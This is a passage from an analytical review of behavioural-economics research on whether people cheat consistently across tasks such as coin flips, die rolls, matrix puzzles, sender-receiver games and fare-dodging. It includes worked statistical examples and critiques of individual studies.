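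At least some of the 19 probably did cheat more as the round went on, although a person could meet the definition without changing. Someone who cheats on 90 per cent of tempting trials throughout has a 59 per cent chance of cheating on all of the last five. But the average run contained about 30 tempting trials, and the same person would have less than a 5 per cent chance of cheating on all of those.

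Whether earlier cheating caused the later cheating is less clear. Students may have needed time to notice that nothing happened when they gave wrong answers, or they may have grown tired of judging dots. Reeck and Ariely argue that people stopped making a moral decision once they began cheating continuously, because their response times on tempting trials fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds. But people could also have become faster through practice, or because someone who has decided to press the same key every time no longer needs to look at the dots.

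Stronger evidence comes from experiments that vary how temptation builds up. Reeck and Ariely describe one in which Welsh and colleagues raised the reward for cheating gradually for some people and abruptly for others. Everyone faced the same reward at the end, but those who had reached it gradually cheated more. Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed data from earlier experiments and found that gradual change made continuous cheating more likely. Belot and van de Ven changed the incentives in a single step, so their results are compatible with these. Past temptation may have little effect when circumstances change suddenly and more when people can move gradually from small lies to larger ones.

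This complicates any measure of consistency taken within one session. If some people slide into constant cheating and others don't, the two groups will differ more in the second half of a task than in the first. Part of that gap may come from what happened during the task rather than from differences they arrived with.

### A lie that has to last a week

*On the Persistence of Dishonesty* (Bortolotti, Kölle and Wenner, 2022) studies how time affects a single lie, rather than whether people lie repeatedly. The researchers recruited MTurk workers for two online sessions a week apart and analysed data from 1,166 of them. Each person flipped a coin twice in private and earned $2 for reporting two heads, or 25 cents for anything else. About 69 per cent reported two heads, compared with the 25 per cent expected if everyone had reported honestly.

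Bortolotti and colleagues expected people to lie less if they had to wait a week for the money, but 68 per cent of those paid at once reported two heads, compared with 73 per cent of those paid later, a difference that chance could explain. In another comparison, some participants learned in advance that they would have to return after a week and repeat their report correctly to get paid, so anyone who lied would have to repeat the lie. In this group, 70 per cent reported two heads, compared with 65 per cent of people who only had to return. Letting people flip the coins a week before reporting, which gave them time to "forget" a bad result, made no clear difference either.

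Each participant had only one pair of coin flips to lie about, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would lie about another pair. Those who repeated a false report after a week had a strong reason to, since changing their answer would have cost them the bonus. The results suggest that a short delay has little effect on the average amount of lying.

### Three tasks over as much as three years

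The most direct evidence on similar tasks comes from *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2025), which measured dishonesty in a varied sample of 1,916 people on three occasions, up to three years apart. The tasks were a mind game, a coin toss and a lottery. In each one, participants could gain by giving a particular answer, and they knew that the researchers couldn't tell whether it was true (Max Planck Society, *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, 2025).

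The researchers varied the type and size of the reward from one occasion to the next. Sometimes a false report earned money, and sometimes it spared the participant tedious work. In all three tasks, more people claimed a win than honest reporting could explain. Thielmann and colleagues conclude that dishonesty was strongly consistent across these contexts "in most cases".

The long gaps make persistence a less likely explanation than it is in a single session. A participant in the study by Duch and colleagues could repeat an answer from five minutes earlier, but few people would feel committed to what they had said about a coin in an online study the year before, if they remembered it at all. The gaps don't rule out persistence, because someone who lied once and got away with it may have learned that these studies are safe to cheat in, but a stable difference between people is the simpler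 explanation.

Changing the reward also helps show why the same people lie repeatedly. If every task had paid cash, they might have lied each time because they were short of money. Needing money doesn't easily explain lying to avoid a boring task. If people lied only for the reward they cared about, some would lie for cash and others to save time, and both groups would count as inconsistent. Strong consistency across both kinds of reward therefore suggests that people differ in something more general than what they want.

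### Counting people who cheat more than once

None of these tasks reveals who lied, so the researchers needed a new statistical model to estimate consistency. Such a model can use the fact that cheats never admit a loss. Anyone who admits losing a game was therefore honest in that game, and anyone who admits losing three games was honest in all three. The rules of the games determine what share of honest people should lose all three, so it is possible to estimate how many people were honest every time from the number who admit three losses.

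Suppose 1,000 people play three games, each with a one-in-four chance of an honest win, and in each game a person either would lie about a loss or wouldn't.

1. In each game, 525 people admit that they lost. Honest people lose three quarters of the time, so there must be 525 / 0.75, or 700, honest people in each game.
2. For any two of the games, 369 people admit losing both. Honest people lose two games with a probability of 0.75², or 0.5625, so 656 people were honest in both.
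3. In all three games, 270 people admit losing. The probability is 0.75³, or about 0.42, so 640 people were honest throughout.

The other counts follow by subtraction. For each pair of games, 656 people were honest in both and 640 of them were also honest in the remaining game, so 16 cheated only in that game. Across the three games, 48 people cheated in exactly one. Similar steps give 84 who cheated in two and 228 who cheated in all three.

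The middle row below shows this example. In the other rows, the cheating rate is still 30 per cent in every game, but consistency is either perfect or absent.

| | Never cheat | Cheat once | Cheat twice | Cheat three times | Admit losing all three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly consistent | 700 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 295 |
| Mostly consistent | 640 | 48 | 84 | 228 | 270 |
| Unrelated | 343 | 441 | 189 | 27 | 145 |

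In every row, 525 people admit losing each game, so a researcher who looked at one game at a time would see no difference between these groups. About twice as many people admit losing all three when the same people cheat each time. In the middle row, 85 per cent of those who cheat in one game also cheat in any given other game, compared with 6 per cent of those who don't.

The same calculation works for games with different chances of winning, so it can be used when one task is a coin toss and another is a mind game. However, it needs people to take part every time. In the study by Thielmann and colleagues, 796 people, about 42 per cent of the sample, did all three tasks. With 800 people in the example above, the estimated share who were honest throughout would have a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the middle row from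 the bottom row, but not from the top row, where the share is only six points higher.

People who stay in a study for years may also differ from those who drop out. If the dropouts behaved less consistently, results from the people who stayed would overstate how consistent the original sample was.

The example also assumes that each person either would or wouldn't lie in a given game. People who lie only some of the time, like many of the Danish students who guessed die rolls, will seem inconsistent from game to game even if their tendency to lie never changes. The method may therefore understate how stable that tendency is.

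### Personality and repeated lying

Thielmann and colleagues also asked whether personality questionnaires could predict who was consistently dishonest. They measured Honesty-Humility, one of six traits in the HEXACO model of personality. People who score low on it tend to be greedy, unfair and willing to ignore social rules. They also measured the Dark Factor, which psychologists describe as the common core of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Shalvi and colleagues quote a definition of it as a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit at other people's expense, along with beliefs that justify doing so.

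Both measures were related to dishonesty and to how consistent it was. According to the Max Planck Society, people who scored high on Honesty-Humility were far less likely to lie repeatedly. Shalvi and colleagues write that the two traits predict how consistently people lie or tell the truth, but they cite the same study, and Thielmann and Hilbig co-wrote both works.

Any trait that predicts single lies will also predict repeated ones, so a link between a trait and repeated lying may show only that the trait predicts single lies. Suppose that people with low Honesty-Humility lie 40 per cent of the time, people with high scores lie 20 per cent of the time, and each occasion is otherwise independent. Over three occasions, 6.4 per cent of low scorers will lie every time, compared with 0.8 per cent of high scorers. Low scorers are eight times as likely to lie on all three occasions, but this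 follows entirely from their being twice as likely to lie on each one.

Consistent behaviour might reflect a moral difference between people, or only how far they trust researchers' promises of anonymity. The personality results make a moral difference more plausible, because if trust were the only explanation, there would be no obvious reason for scores on a questionnaire about fairness and greed to predict who lied. Both explanations could be partly right.

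### A trait for one kind of lie

Thielmann and colleagues call their results strong evidence that dishonesty is a trait. They have a good case if a trait means a lasting difference between people that affects how they act when they face the same kind of choice. The participants faced that choice in different games, for different rewards and sometimes years apart. Their behaviour would be hard to explain if honesty depended only on the immediate situation.

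In everyday use, though, calling someone dishonest suggests that they would also mislead a colleague or keep a lost wallet. The three tasks can't test that, because they were designed to be alike in the ways that seemed to matter most. Thielmann defends the design by arguing that earlier researchers compared very different situations and then blamed the low correlations on inconsistent people. She argues that it makes most sense to look for consistent behaviour in situations with a similar structure. But she also warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another, and says that past behaviour never predicts future behaviour perfectly.

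Given that limit, the results conflict less with the older research than the Max Planck Society's announcement implies. Hartshorne and May doubted that a child who cheated on a vocabulary test would also steal a dime, but their doctrine of specificity allows for consistency between situations as alike as a mind game, a coin toss and a lottery.

Thielmann and colleagues found that broad questions about fairness and greed have some value in predicting who lies about a coin, which the doctrine doesn't easily explain. If conduct were just a set of habits learned for particular situations, those questions should be poor predictors. The finding suggests that part of the difference between people extends beyond the tasks themselves. How far it extends depends on whether people behave the same way when the structure of the task changes. In all three tasks, the money or time came from researchers,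 no other participant was worse off, and nobody could prove that a particular person had lied. In a sender-receiver game, a lie can cost another player money and the experimenter can see who told it, so a person who lies freely about coins might have two new reasons to be honest.

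## The same people in different kinds of task

Cheating tasks differ in whether a lie harms another player and in what the experimenter knows. The four main tasks, in their usual forms, also differ in what the lie is about, whether a person can tell a small lie, and whether a true statement can deceive.

| | Coin flip | Die roll | Matrix task | Sender-receiver game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a false report is about | Luck | Luck | The person's own performance | What another player would earn |
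| Can people lie a little? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who loses money | The experimenter | The experimenter | The experimenter | Another participant |
| Can the experimenter learn the truth? | Usually not | Usually not | Often, through hidden codes | Yes |
| Can a true report mislead? | No | No | No | Yes |

On the threshold account, these differences change how many people cheat but not how people rank in their willingness to cheat. The ranking changes only when people react differently to the same feature of a task. To predict who will cheat in which task, we therefore need to know which people care about each feature, as well as how much it changes cheating on average.

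### Luck and performance

Some people may find it easier to claim a lucky draw than a skill they don't have. Two experiments mentioned earlier, by Gravert (2013) and by Kajackaite (2018) in *Lying about luck versus lying about performance*, compared luck with puzzles. Their results conflict on which leads to more lying, and both compared only averages.

Different motives in the two tasks could change who cheats more. Gerlach and colleagues point out that in a matrix task, wanting to look honest conflicts with wanting to look competent. Someone who is proud of being good with numbers may inflate a puzzle score but see no point in lying about a die. Another may feel that hard work on the puzzles has earned them a little extra. A third may think only a lie about ability is shameful.

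Differences in ability also make it hard to compare people's cheating across tasks. A person who solves 18 of 20 matrices can falsely claim only two more, whereas someone who solves five can falsely claim 15. If both cheated as much as they could, their dishonesty scores would be very different on the matrices but the same on a die roll.

### Small lies and complete ones

A coin flip allows only a complete lie, while die rolls and matrix tasks also allow small ones. Gerlach and colleagues cite an experiment by Hilbig and Hessler (2013) in which people became less willing to lie as the distance between the truth and the profitable report grew. This suggests that people who only stretch the truth will cheat on dice and matrices but be honest about coins, while people willing to tell a complete lie will cheat on all three.

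The average rates of lying fit this prediction. In the meta-analysis, more people lied about die rolls than about coin flips, as expected if some people will stretch the truth but not lie outright. An experiment that records the actual outcomes could test the prediction by checking whether almost everyone who lies about a coin flip also lies about a low die roll.

### Someone who loses

Gneezy's senders lied half as often when the receiver stood to lose $10 instead of $1. To find out which people are deterred by harming someone else, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Gruber (2019), in *Do the altruists lie less?*, measured how much each person cared about other people's earnings, then gave everyone a chance to lie for money. Altruists lied less than others when the lie cost somebody else money. When the lie affected nobody else's pay, they found no evidence that altruists were more honest.

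Adding a victim can therefore change who lies without changing the overall rate of lying. Suppose half of a group are altruists and half are selfish, and 40 per cent of each half would lie about a coin. In a sender-receiver game, where a lie harms another player, 20 per cent of the altruists and 60 per cent of the selfish people lie. The overall rate is 40 per cent in both tasks, but the correlation between lying in one and lying in the other (phi) is at most 0.58, even if people within each half are as consistent as these rates allow. Some altruists stop lying when there is a victim, and some selfish people lie only in the game, perhaps because it pays more.

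### Whether the experimenter could know

In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) paid people according to the number they reported drawing. In one version the draw was private, and in another the experimenter could check it. More people told partial lies when the draw was private. Gerlach and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people lie less overall when the experimenter can check.

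A partial lie doesn't hide the lying if the experimenter can see the real number. So when outcomes are recorded rather than private, people who mind being known as liars should stop lying, and most of those who still lie should claim the maximum.

A sender knows that the experimenter will see the message, so people who care about looking honest, like David in the earlier example, should be more honest in a sender-receiver game than when they report coin flips. The matrix task is harder to classify. Participants aren't told about the hidden codes, so most of them probably think their cheating is private. Anyone who suspects a code will assume their results are being recorded, and may report them honestly even after cheating on a coin flip.

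### True messages meant to mislead

In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2009) asked senders what they expected the receiver to do, to identify those who told the truth in order to mislead. Counting these senders as honest weakens correlations with other tasks.

Suppose 30 per cent of people are willing to deceive for money in any task. In the sender-receiver game, a third of them expect the receiver not to believe them, so they send a true message. The experimenter then sees a 20 per cent rate of lying, and the correlation between sending a false message and being willing to deceive is 0.76 instead of 1. The people misclassified as honest are likely to be those who think hardest about strategy.

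Counting everyone who tells the truth but expects disbelief as a deceiver would overstate deception. Some of them tell the truth because they think it is right or because the true message is the safe choice. The problem also depends on the game. Senders in Gneezy's game generally expected receivers to follow the message, so few of them had reason to mislead with the truth.

Gerlach and colleagues note that sender-receiver games also show the sender the false message as an option, while people in the other tasks have to realise for themselves that they could misreport. Someone who reports a die roll honestly because lying never occurred to them may well choose the false message when the experimenter offers it.

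### The missing sender-receiver studies

The 2019 meta-analysis found no comparison between the sender-receiver game and another task. Experimenters have since given the same online participants both a sender-receiver game and a matrix task, but mainly to test whether reminders of past conduct change average behaviour. Published correlations between misleading a receiver and cheating in a private task are still scarce, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether people who lie about coin tosses also deceive other players.

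One coin flip and one message per person would be a poor test of whether the same people lie in both tasks. At the average lying rates in the meta-analysis, the correlation (phi) between the two kinds of lie could be at most 0.64, and luck in the coin flip would lower that maximum to about 0.31. If people were half that consistent, the correlation would be about 0.15, and a study would need roughly 350 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

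Some studies combine two other kinds of task but use them to compare populations. Hugh-Jones (2016), in *Honesty, Beliefs About Honesty, and Economic Growth in 15 Countries*, gave people a coin flip and an online quiz on which they could cheat, and compared average honesty across countries. The averages on the two tasks could be correlated across countries even if cheating on them were unrelated within each country, as with the two laboratories in the earlier example.

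### Pictures, throws and chin-ups

The evidence on individuals comes from a few small studies with unusual tasks. *How often do you cheat?* (Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer, 2024) tested 63 students at Saarland University in Germany, most of them studying sport. Each student did three tasks and reported the results.

In the first task, students looked at 80 pairs of pictures for eight seconds each and earned three cents whenever they said they had spotted a difference. Half of the pairs were identical. In the second, they threw 50 soft balls at a bucket three metres away, in five rounds of ten, and earned five cents for each hit they wrote down. In the third, they held themselves in a chin-up position, watched a timer and earned three cents for each second they reported lasting. The experimenter left the room for the throws and chin-ups, but a hidden camera recorded the true results.

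On the pictures, 37 students claimed to have found at least one difference that didn't exist. On the throws, 31 reported too many hits, and on the chin-ups 35 reported too many seconds. If cheating in one task were unrelated to cheating in the others, some students would still cheat in all three by chance:

| Tasks in which the student over-reported | Students | Expected if unrelated, from the task totals | Expected if unrelated, from the student counts |
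|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| One | 28 | 21.4 | 24.2 |
| Two | 17 | 25.6 | 23.0 |
| Three | 10 | 10.1 | 7.3 |

The table has two columns of expected numbers because the published figures disagree. The task totals add up to 103 cases of over-reporting, but the counts of students add up to only 92. Either way, about as many students over-reported in all three tasks as would be expected by chance. The student counts imply an average correlation (phi) of about 0.05 between pairs of tasks.

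Leisge and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the extent of dishonesty was stable. They put each student's three over-reports on a common scale and calculated how far the three scores varied around that student's average. They took behaviour to be stable because this variation was not reliably above 0.219, the value they chose to represent a small effect.

That test provides only weak evidence of stability, since failing to show that people vary doesn't show that they don't. Most students varied little because they cheated little or not at all in each task. The test also ranks people instead of averaging them, so a minority who cheated heavily in one task and lightly in another had limited influence on the result.

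The average variation is more useful. It would be 0 if every student had the same score in every task, and about 0.67 if the tasks were unrelated. The actual figure was 0.50, which implies an average correlation of about 0.25 between tasks. In a separate statistical model in the same paper, differences between students account for 24 per cent of the variation in over-reporting, which is almost the same result. With 63 students, the true correlation could easily be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.4.

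Students who exaggerated a lot in one task therefore tended to exaggerate somewhat more in the others, although counting who over-reported shows almost no pattern. Honest mistakes may explain the difference. Leisge and colleagues acknowledge that students could have imagined a difference between pictures or miscounted their hits. One such mistake makes an honest student count as an over-reporter but adds very little to the amount over-reported.

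A correlation of 0.25 is close to the 0.2 that Hartshorne and May found among schoolchildren. The luck that obscures cheating in coin flips can't explain why the correlation is so low, because the researchers knew each student's true result. In the picture task, where each student had 40 chances to cheat, over-reporting was also highly consistent from item to item. The three tasks were alike in most respects. In each, students reported their own performance, could exaggerate by any amount, apparently unobserved, and took money only from the experimenter. If cheating on pictures predicts cheating on chin-ups this weakly, we should expect an even weaker link with a game that adds a victim, unless something peculiar to the sports tasks kept the correlation down. For example, sports students may care more about an honest chin-up time than about an honest score on a picture puzzle.

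### Pointless rules and die rolls

*Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* (Gross and De Dreu, 2020) compared two tasks that look less alike. In the first, each person put 30 balls one by one into a blue or a yellow bucket on a computer screen. Each ball earned five cents in the blue bucket and ten cents in the yellow one. The rule was to use the blue bucket, but the instructions gave no reason for the rule and no penalty for breaking it. A person who put every ball in the yellow bucket earned an extra €1.50.

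About eight days later, 65 of the original 70 people came back, rolled a die in private six times and reported each roll. They were paid half the value, in euros, of one report picked at random. The average report was 3.86, while honest reports would average 3.5. On average, people had put 22 of the 30 balls in the blue bucket, and those who had followed the rule more closely tended to report lower rolls. The Spearman correlation, which compares people's ranks, was −0.29.

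Luck in the die rolls probably makes that correlation look weaker than it is. The published results imply that people's average reports had a standard deviation of about 0.92. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.70 in the average of six honest rolls. At least about 40 per cent of the variation in reports therefore came from something other than luck, and correcting for luck could strengthen the correlation to about −0.44. But the sample was small, and even before correction the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to −0.50.

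This link is between two different acts. Putting a ball in the yellow bucket breaks a rule but, unlike misreporting a die roll, doesn't involve saying anything false. The tasks were also a week apart, so people were unlikely to be just repeating a recent decision.

The shared tendency may be obedience rather than honesty. Someone who gives up money to follow a pointless rule about buckets may report a die roll correctly because the instructions say to, not because they think lying is wrong. Gross and De Dreu point out that the bucket task openly relies on telling people what to do. If obedience explains the correlation, rule-following should predict die-roll reports much better than it predicts messages in a sender-receiver game, where no instruction forbids the false message. If honesty explains it, rule-following should predict both about equally well. Wanting money could also produce the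 correlation, since someone who needs an extra euro has the same reason to cheat in both tasks.

In a second experiment, Gross and De Dreu used the bucket task to sort 118 people into high and low rule-followers, and brought them back in pairs about two weeks later. Each partner rolled a die privately, and the pair earned money only if they reported the same number. The second partner saw the first one's report before rolling, so could easily match it by lying. Pairs with at least one high rule-follower did less of this coordinated cheating. The bucket task predicted cheating even in a game where a lie also helps somebody else. But one partner's honesty limits what the other can gain, so the result is weaker evidence about each individual than private die rolls by people playing alone.

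Duch and colleagues also found a positive link between under-declaring earnings and cheating on a die roll. These results all suggest some consistency, though not much.

### Pasting text and over-reporting scores

One experiment suggests otherwise. In Skowronek's *Disentangling Dishonesty*, people could break the rules of a typing task in two ways, by pasting text they were supposed to type or by reporting a false score. Skowronek calls the first "cheating" and the second "lying", but both count as cheating in the broader sense used so far, so it is clearer to call them pasting and over-reporting.

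The 278 participants, recruited online in the United States, had 90 seconds to type the string "Aa1Bb2Cc3Dd4Ee5" as many times as they could. The text box had room for 20 copies, and a counter above it went up by one for each correct string, typed or pasted. Afterwards, participants learned that their bonus would depend on the score they reported. They could report up to 25, so even someone who had filled the box by pasting could overstate their score by five.

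| | Over-reported | Did not over-report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted | 5 | 46 | 51 |
| Did not paste | 47 | 180 | 227 |
| Total | 52 | 226 | 278 |

If the two offences were unrelated, about 9.5 people would be expected to have committed both, but only five did. About 10 per cent of the people who pasted also over-reported, compared with 21 per cent of those who didn't paste (phi = −0.11).

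Skowronek concludes that people's willingness to be dishonest depends on the kind of dishonesty. One interpretation is that pasting and over-reporting come from separate dispositions, so some people will exploit a shortcut but won't state a falsehood, while others will inflate a number but won't paste. If the two dispositions were unrelated, phi should be close to zero. A truly negative phi would mean that people who are willing to do one are less willing than average to do the other, which is a stronger and more surprising claim. The data don't establish this, because unrelated offences would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time.

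#### One offence in place of the other

The same disposition could also produce a negative phi if one offence makes the other unnecessary. People who pasted did so about 13 times on average, whereas those who over-reported added fewer than four strings. Anyone who had tripled their score by pasting had less reason and less room to over-report it. The nine people who pasted all 20 strings could add only five more, while an honest typist with the average score of five could add 20.

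Suppose 100 of the 278 people are willing to cheat, and half of them paste while the other half miss that chance and over-report instead. Phi would then be about −0.22, even though the same willingness to cheat leads to both offences. Guilt could also make phi negative, if people who have pasted try to make up for it by reporting honestly.

In a closely related study, Skowronek gave 192 people the same typing task but no way to paste, and 26 per cent of them over-reported. In the study where people could both paste and over-report, 19 per cent over-reported. The comparison is rough, but we would expect this difference if some people who would have pasted over-reported instead when they couldn't.

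If replacement explains the whole difference, and people who don't paste over-report 21 per cent of the time in either study, then about half of the would-be pasters over-reported when pasting was impossible. The phi between willingness to paste and willingness to over-report would then be about +0.25 instead of −0.11. This estimate is very rough, because the two studies used separate samples and the difference of seven percentage points between them could be due to chance. But it shows how a positive link between two kinds of dishonesty could look negative when one task offers both.

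#### Miscounting

Some of the 52 over-reporters may have made an honest mistake, as Skowronek warns. Despite the counter, 28 per cent of participants, or about 78 people, reported *fewer* strings than they had completed, which cost them money. Most of them were out by one or two, as were more than half of the over-reporters. If honest errors are about as likely to go up as down, they could account for most of the small over-reports. Misreporting in both directions averaged out to 0.25 strings per person, which is not reliably different from zero.

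Miscounting unrelated to pasting would push phi towards zero, so it doesn't explain a negative value by itself, but it makes the value much harder to interpret. If only about 25 people deliberately over-reported, we would expect four or five of them to have also pasted if the two offences were unrelated. The five people who did both would then be about as many as expected, and some of those five may have miscounted too.

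The negative phi is therefore weak evidence for separate dispositions. A better experiment would put the two temptations in separate tasks with separate payments, so that making money from one offence didn't change how attractive the other was. It would also ignore small errors in people's reports.

#### Coming back for more

Skowronek's other experiments are better evidence that pasting and over-reporting differ. In a 60-second version of the task, Skowronek randomly gave about 290 people the chance to paste and about 290 others the chance to over-report. Participants then chose between another round, which paid four cents a string, and a short survey, which paid 30 cents.

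Of the people who had pasted, 70 per cent chose another round, compared with 20 per cent of the honest people who could have pasted. Among those who could over-report, 23 per cent of over-reporters and 15 per cent of honest people chose another round, a difference that could be due to chance. A repeat of the experiment gave similar results, with 62 per cent of pasters and 20 per cent of over-reporters choosing another round.

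Miscounting can't explain that gap. About half of the over-reporters could have been honest people who miscounted, judging by how often people under-reported in the first of these experiments. If that half chose another round as often as other honest people did, the real liars would have chosen one about 31 per cent of the time, which is still far less often than the pasters.

Money explains some of it. Someone who types honestly and adds one or two strings would probably earn less than the 30 cents offered for the survey, while someone who pastes 15 strings would earn 60. But more than half of the people who had pasted fewer than eight strings also came back. Pasters said they felt cleverer and enjoyed the task more than over-reporters did. They don't seem to have felt less guilty, since pasters in another experiment reported more guilt than over-reporters. Skowronek also asked 194 other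 people to judge the two kinds of cheating, and they rated them about equally unethical and harmful but thought pasting was more likely to cost a participant their pay.

These experiments show that the two kinds of cheating feel different and lead to different choices. But each person had only one way to cheat, so the experiments can't show whether the people who paste would also over-report.

Caliari and Soraperra (2025), in *Dishonesty*, also studied whether people seek out temptation, and found much stronger consistency. About 50 per cent of their participants sought an opportunity to cheat and then used it, while 40 per cent didn't seek one and stayed honest when they faced one anyway. If the remaining 10 per cent did one but not the other, phi between seeking and cheating is about 0.8. Both choices concern the same temptation, so a person who had already decided to cheat only had to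 follow through. The correlation between planning an offence and committing it can be high even if the correlation between that offence and a different kind is low.

### What counts as the same disposition

A woman might always lie about coin flips but never mislead another player or exaggerate her puzzle scores. She may be consistently following a rule of her own, such as "take money from institutions when luck is involved, but don't hurt people or pretend to be clever". Anyone who knows the rule can easily predict her behaviour in each task, but a researcher who scores her for dishonesty will rank her near the top of the group in one task and near the bottom in the other two.

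Whether a person has one disposition or several depends partly on how broadly we define a disposition. If researchers explain every low correlation by saying that the two tasks measured different dispositions, no result could count against stable character. They can test the claim that people are consistent only if they say in advance which features of the tasks matter, and therefore which tasks should have correlated results.

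The threshold account makes the strongest prediction, that people rank in the same order in every task. If that were true, we could fairly speak of one disposition called honesty. The finding that victims deter altruists more than other people is evidence against a single ranking, since it means that some people's ranks change when a task has a victim.

Alternatively, behaviour in each task may depend on several narrower dispositions. Reluctance to hurt others would matter in a sender-receiver game but hardly at all in a coin flip. Obedience would matter in both the bucket task and a die roll, and concern for appearances would matter wherever the experimenter keeps a record. Behaviour in two tasks would then correlate to the extent that it depended on the same dispositions. This would explain why Thielmann and colleagues found strong consistency across tasks with the same structure, while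 the results from Leisge and colleagues' three tasks imply a correlation of only about 0.25.

That correlation of 0.25 may still reflect a weak general tendency, with people who cheat in one kind of task slightly more likely than others to cheat in most kinds. But how much a person cheated in one task accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in cheating in another. It would be misleading to call someone a dishonest person, in the sense of someone likely to deceive whoever they deal with, because they cheated in one task.

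To test which account is right, researchers could give several hundred people many rounds of a private coin flip, changing one feature at a time. In one version, a false report would take the money from another participant. In another, the computer would visibly record the toss. If people's ranking by how much they cheated stayed the same in every version, the results would be consistent with the threshold account. If adding a victim changed the ranking, and altruists moved towards the honest end, the researchers would have identified one of the narrower dispositions and measured how much apparent honesty is concern for other people.

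## Personality scores and conduct outside the laboratory

Few researchers have given the same people several kinds of cheating task, but two kinds of indirect evidence can help. If one personality score predicts cheating in many tasks, those tasks probably have something in common. And if people who cheat in a laboratory also dodge fares or keep money that isn't theirs, the laboratory task probably measures something that affects behavior elsewhere.

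### Honesty-Humility

The best evidence on personality comes from the 16 dice and coin studies that Heck and colleagues pooled. Participants also answered ten questions on Honesty-Humility, which cover sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. One is about whether they would steal a million dollars if they were sure they would never get caught.

An estimated 38 per cent of people one standard deviation below average on Honesty-Humility (lower than about five people in six) were prepared to lie, compared with 15 per cent of people one standard deviation above average. At two standard deviations below and above, the estimates were 54 and 9 per cent. The odds of being prepared to lie roughly halve with each standard deviation increase in the score (odds ratio 0.53, plausible range 0.47 to 0.60).

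The modesty questions, which are about being unassuming, predicted lying about as well as the fairness questions, which practically ask people whether they cheat. This suggests that the link between the questionnaire and cheating is not trivial. The link was also no weaker in the half of the studies where at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the task, which is evidence against the possibility that people were matching their behaviour to answers they had just given.

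No other trait predicted cheating nearly as well as Honesty-Humility. Emotionality, which includes anxiety, did not predict it, perhaps because nobody could get caught. Agreeableness, from the older Big Five model of personality, had a weaker link to cheating (odds ratio 0.75), but it did not improve the prediction once Honesty-Humility was taken into account.

All 16 studies used structurally similar tasks, as did the later study in which Thielmann and colleagues linked Honesty-Humility to repeated lying. Heck and colleagues cite single studies in which the trait also predicted cheating on anagrams and on a self-marked knowledge quiz, but they leave open whether the link is as robust on those tasks.

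### How much consistency a shared trait implies

Heck and colleagues' estimates imply a correlation of about −0.26 between a person's Honesty-Humility score and their willingness to lie. Correcting for the questionnaire's reliability of 0.74 brings the correlation to about −0.3.

Suppose that the trait correlates at −0.3 with cheating in task A and at −0.3 with cheating in task B, and that nothing else connects the two tasks. People who are one standard deviation above average in cheating on A will be, on average, 0.3 standard deviations below the mean on the trait, and therefore only 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) standard deviations above the mean in cheating on B. The correlation between the tasks is thus 0.09. If 26 per cent of people cheat in each task, 33 per cent of those who cheat in A will also cheat in B, compared with 24 per cent of those who are honest in A.

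Other things may connect the tasks as well. If *s* is the correlation between cheating in A and cheating in B among people with the same trait score, the overall correlation is

(−0.3 × −0.3) + *s* × √((1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.3²)) = 0.09 + 0.91*s*

The tasks correlate at 0.64 if *s* is 0.6 and don't correlate at all if *s* is −0.1, even though the trait predicts cheating in both tasks in either case. A personality score can therefore predict cheating in several tasks whether people are very consistent across them or hardly consistent at all. A single trait would have to correlate at 0.5 with cheating in each task to produce even the correlation of 0.25 implied by Leisge and colleagues' results.

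### Disposition and opportunity

A trait that restrains cheating should matter most when people have a chance to cheat. In *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, Markowitz and Levine (2021) gave 114 University of Oregon students four minutes to work on 20 matrices. Some shredded their worksheets before reporting a score, while the others handed theirs in.

Honesty-Humility correlated at −0.10 with the scores claimed by students who could destroy the evidence, and at −0.40 with the number of matrices the other students had actually solved. If students low in the trait cheated more, the link should have been stronger in the first group. Cheating can't explain a link with correct answers, so students who scored low on the trait may have been better at the puzzles or tried harder.

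Markowitz and Levine take the pattern as a sign that opportunity can tempt even people with honest dispositions, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the groups just missed statistical significance. They also compared one group's claims with the other group's correct answers, so the difference could reflect miscounting as well as cheating. When they compared the two groups' claims, they found no reliable sign that the effect of opportunity depended on the trait.

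They then analysed data on 5,757 people from the multi-laboratory replication of the Ten Commandments experiment. People who had the chance to cheat claimed 0.18 more matrices on average than those who didn't. This gap didn't reliably vary with Honesty-Humility, but there was very little cheating for the trait to predict. The best estimate was that the gap shrank by 0.16 matrices for each point on the trait's five-point scale. If scores were as spread out as they were in Oregon, the gap would be about 0.26 matrices for people one standard deviation below average and 0.10 for people one standard deviation above, roughly the same ratio as 38 to 15 per cent. The large sample therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the findings from dice and coins.

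### Fare-dodgers in Lyon

In *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016) compared laboratory cheating with fare-dodging. Recruiters in Lyon approached passengers as they got off trams and buses, and invited those without a monthly pass to a study of transport. They told passengers to keep their used tickets, supposedly so that the researchers could replace them. At the end of the study, an assistant offered a free day pass in exchange for a valid ticket. Of the 244 people recruited this way, 102 had no ticket to show.

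Before that, each person had rolled a die in private and reported its colour. The three colours were equally likely, and blue paid nothing, yellow €3 and red €5. Among people without a ticket, 64 per cent reported red, compared with 46 per cent of ticket holders. If everyone had been honest, about a third would have reported red, so an estimated 46 per cent of people without a ticket and 19 per cent of ticket holders would have claimed red whatever they rolled.

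Those results imply a correlation (phi) of 0.18 between travelling without a ticket and reporting red. Correcting for luck in the die roll raises it to at least 0.29. The link also held after Dai and colleagues allowed for age, income, attitudes to risk and views on fare-dodging. Still, nobody could have used the die to pick out the fare-dodgers, because half of the 130 people who reported red had a valid ticket.

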